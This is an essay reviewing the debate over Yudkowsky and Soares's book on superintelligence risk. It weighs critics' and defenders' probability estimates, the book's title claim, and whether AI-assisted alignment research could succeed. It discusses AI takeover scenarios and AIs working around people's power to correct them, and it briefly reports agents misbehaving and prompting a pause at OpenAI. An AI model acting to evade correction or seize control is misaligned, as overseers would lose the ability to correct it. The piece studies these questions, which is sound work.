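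Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, reports a similar complaint from the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. In a footnote to *The title is reasonable* (2025), he says both accuse Yudkowsky of sliding between the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything important before it. Arnold thinks something like this is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky, though not about the book's title.

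Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, didn't think Collier had described Yudkowsky and Soares's views in a way they would recognize. But he made the concession that most helps her when he said the idea that AI would pass quickly from village idiot to Einstein had turned out to be "quite wrong". If AI spends a long time in that range, people may be able to use systems that aren't strongly superhuman to help with alignment research.

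Zvi agrees this is a major source of hope, although he expects the period to last years, not decades. He also thinks people are already getting plenty of warnings and ignoring them. That now seems a little too gloomy, since OpenAI did pause in 2026 after its agents misbehaved, though only for weeks at a time.

Gradual progress might only postpone the problem. One commenter pointed out that a person working with a chess program could once beat the program playing alone, but now the person only adds mistakes. He expects human control over AI to end for the same reason. If he is right, the years of practice matter because they determine what goals the AIs have by the time people can no longer correct them.

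The other main disagreement is over what counts as a superintelligence. Harms says that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier replies that such a machine could take over the world by definition, but she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could. Biologists she spoke to were extremely skeptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in these stories without many slow experiments. She doesn't believe there is some level of IQ at which a machine can conquer the world, because that also depends on how people and other AIs respond.

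She is right that the definition has changed, because the book defines superintelligence by prediction and steering and argues separately that it would defeat us. Arnold also defines "it" as an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. Overpowers can't be false on that definition, but the title becomes a warning about a smaller class of machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares would still have to show that the machines companies are trying to build belong to that class.

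### What the argument relies on

The book's defenders most often reply that it doesn't rely on what a critic has attacked. Between them, Harms and Zvi say it doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump in ability, a single AI, better algorithms, a particular design, malice, or its authors' overconfidence. One of Zvi's readers noticed the pattern and asked him for the "fair minimal set" of things the core argument does rely on.

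Most of the individual corrections are accurate, but they only list what the book's argument doesn't need, which gives critics nothing to test. The argument depends largely on the subclaims Unaligned, Overpowers and Irreversible. Collier's exchange with Harms suggests that it also depends on the premise that whatever people learn before the decisive attempt will fall short. This premise is easy to miss because the conditions of the full claim in the book's introduction mention only current techniques and the present understanding of AI.

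Arnold lists reasons to think people will fall short in alignment research even with help from AI systems. Nobody has good training data for this research, or a reliable way to check whether a piece of it is useful. Months of open-ended research require an AI to set itself new goals and keep looking for ways around obstacles, including people's power to correct it. The work would also have the AI thinking about how to build a smarter version of itself and how to manage its relationship with humans, the same skills a dangerous AI would use.

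These are serious reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that such help must fail. Checking research is often easier than producing it, and the AIs needn't all be as capable or as independent as the ones people fear.

Arnold also points out that the printed book omits the source of much of its authors' confidence. MIRI held workshops on how to build an AI that would let people correct it or switch it off. The mathematicians who attended included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. Arnold thinks the book should at least have mentioned this, because readers wonder why its authors are so sure.

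Repeated failures by able people are evidence that a problem is hard, but weaker evidence that others will fail. The authors admit in their supplement that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

### Arguing for 90 percent

Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6 percent chance of disaster by considering five ways humanity could avoid it, and Harms checked the list with him in conversation. He gave a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds an AI able to seize power, 70 percent that ordinary training makes such AIs safe, 70 percent that better methods succeed if training doesn't, 60 percent that people catch the AIs misbehaving and shut them down, and 20 percent that the AIs can't win anyway. Disaster requires all five to fail, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026.

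Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Each figure should assume that the earlier hopes have already failed, and people rarely adjust enough for that. If ordinary training has failed badly, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog believed, and the people in charge may be less competent. Lowering the third figure from 70 to 30 percent and the fourth from 60 to 30 percent raises the risk to about 10.6 percent, four times the original estimate. Harms adds that such a list can leave out routes to disaster, such as somebody using an obedient AI to build a weapon.

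This is a strong criticism of 2.6 percent, but it doesn't support a figure close to 95 percent. Bentham's Bulldog had also complained that the book fails to justify Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Harms replied that the book doesn't try to. He says its thesis is that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of this. He thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares "is making an error", because no single book on such a controversial subject should leave anyone that sure.

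A commenter under the post answered that this concedes the critics' point, because people who buy a book with this title can reasonably expect it to explain why death is almost certain, and can reasonably complain if it explains only why death is possible. The commenter suggested that the authors should have warned in the introduction that a short book couldn't hold all the reasons for their confidence.

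Harms's distinction is valid. A book can argue that a bridge will collapse without saying how probable that is. But if the book's evidence shows only that the bridge might collapse, an engineer who points this out has found a fault in the argument. The city would also probably respond differently to a warning that the bridge might collapse than to a warning that it will.

Harms came closer to agreeing with Collier in a reply that appears to be his. He wrote that the book doesn't argue that building superintelligence would certainly kill us, and that he would raise an eyebrow at anyone who became as confident as Yudkowsky just from reading it. He thought the book offered an argument for why superintelligence will kill us all, and that Collier was marking it down for not being a watertight proof. She answered that the near-certainty rests on particular beliefs about how the future will go,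 which the authors should have stated and defended.

### Arnold's defence of the title

Arnold wrote *The title is reasonable* because people on his own side kept apologizing for the book's title. Some of them said Yudkowsky and Soares had exaggerated. He answers that the two have said the same thing for years and plainly believe it. Others thought such confidence would damage the credibility of everyone in AI safety, and he replies that Yudkowsky and Soares made no obvious mistakes in reasoning.

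Arnold compares the title to a hypothetical 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all". Such a book would probably have been wrong, since some people would survive, but he wouldn't have thought its author unreasonable, especially if the text admitted that a lesser catastrophe was possible. He also quotes the online supplement, which says the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude" and compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

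The comparison is a fair defence of blunt language, but it's less helpful as evidence, because doctors know what poison does from thousands of cases.

Arnold's main argument is that most people who reject the title claim haven't contradicted it. The claim is conditional on present understanding of AI, so in his view someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better before superintelligence arrives doesn't disagree with the book. One commenter called this a motte and bailey, defending a modest claim while hoping that people will accept a bolder one. The modest claim is that superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal, and the bolder one is that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a very long pause.

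Arnold admitted that his wording had been somewhat like that and said he would change the post. Harms, if he wrote the reply to Collier, had been harsher about the narrow reading, calling it "dumb" because what matters is whether our future skill at alignment will be good enough. Kendiukhov and others have asked critics to keep the title claim separate from the case for the ban, which is good advice for defenders too. The title claim can be true even if researchers are on course to make its condition obsolete, and a long worldwide ban would then be much harder to justify.

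The commenter who made the charge still estimated a high risk of disaster. The commenter expected companies to have AI capable of taking over all safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Assuming companies spent 5 percent of their resources on safety, the commenter estimated about a 70 percent chance that they would fail to hand the work over safely if they used those resources as they probably will, and 25 percent if they used them well. The commenter also estimated that, after a safe handover, the AIs would have about an 80 percent chance of keeping later systems safe. Together these estimates imply a 76 percent chance of disaster if companies use the resources as expected and 40 percent if they use them well. The commenter called the model crude, thought reality was probably somewhat better, and later decided that one of the figures behind the 70 percent was too pessimistic.

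Another participant doubted that companies could get so much safety work out of AIs without slowing down first. The commenter replied that the objection deserved more thought and might substantially raise the risk estimate.

### What the safety side concedes

Arnold puts the chance that everyone would die at only about 60 percent, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80 percent. Zvi says Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, though he thinks they hold themselves to higher standards than most of their critics do. Wildeford also finds them overconfident and calls himself "very optimistic" about advanced AI, but says that anyone who isn't at least a little "doomer" hasn't understood the situation. Shlegeris considers the first two parts of the book the best available introduction for the general public, but he doubts the book's conclusion because of the changes he expects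 before superintelligence arrives.

Another commenter on Arnold's post, apparently the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, thinks the authors are defending the claim that the risk is above 98 percent, and he calls that unreasonable. He says a risk above 20 percent would be much easier to defend and would still support many of the book's conclusions. He worries that thoughtful readers will reject the whole message because its strongest version is so easy to attack.

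Alexander says the moderates think caution keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. Arnold adds that Yudkowsky and Soares toned themselves down for about eight years and think the result was an AI race led by OpenAI.

Nanda's 20 percent would justify a great deal of caution, but it leaves options other than a ban. If it were nearly certain that any superintelligence built in the near future would kill everyone, preventing one from being built would be the only policy that mattered. Collier argues that once doom is merely possible, people have to compare risks and consider how other advanced AI systems might change them. Inspections, slower releases and AI-assisted safety research could each be worthwhile, and a ban would have to be weighed against them.
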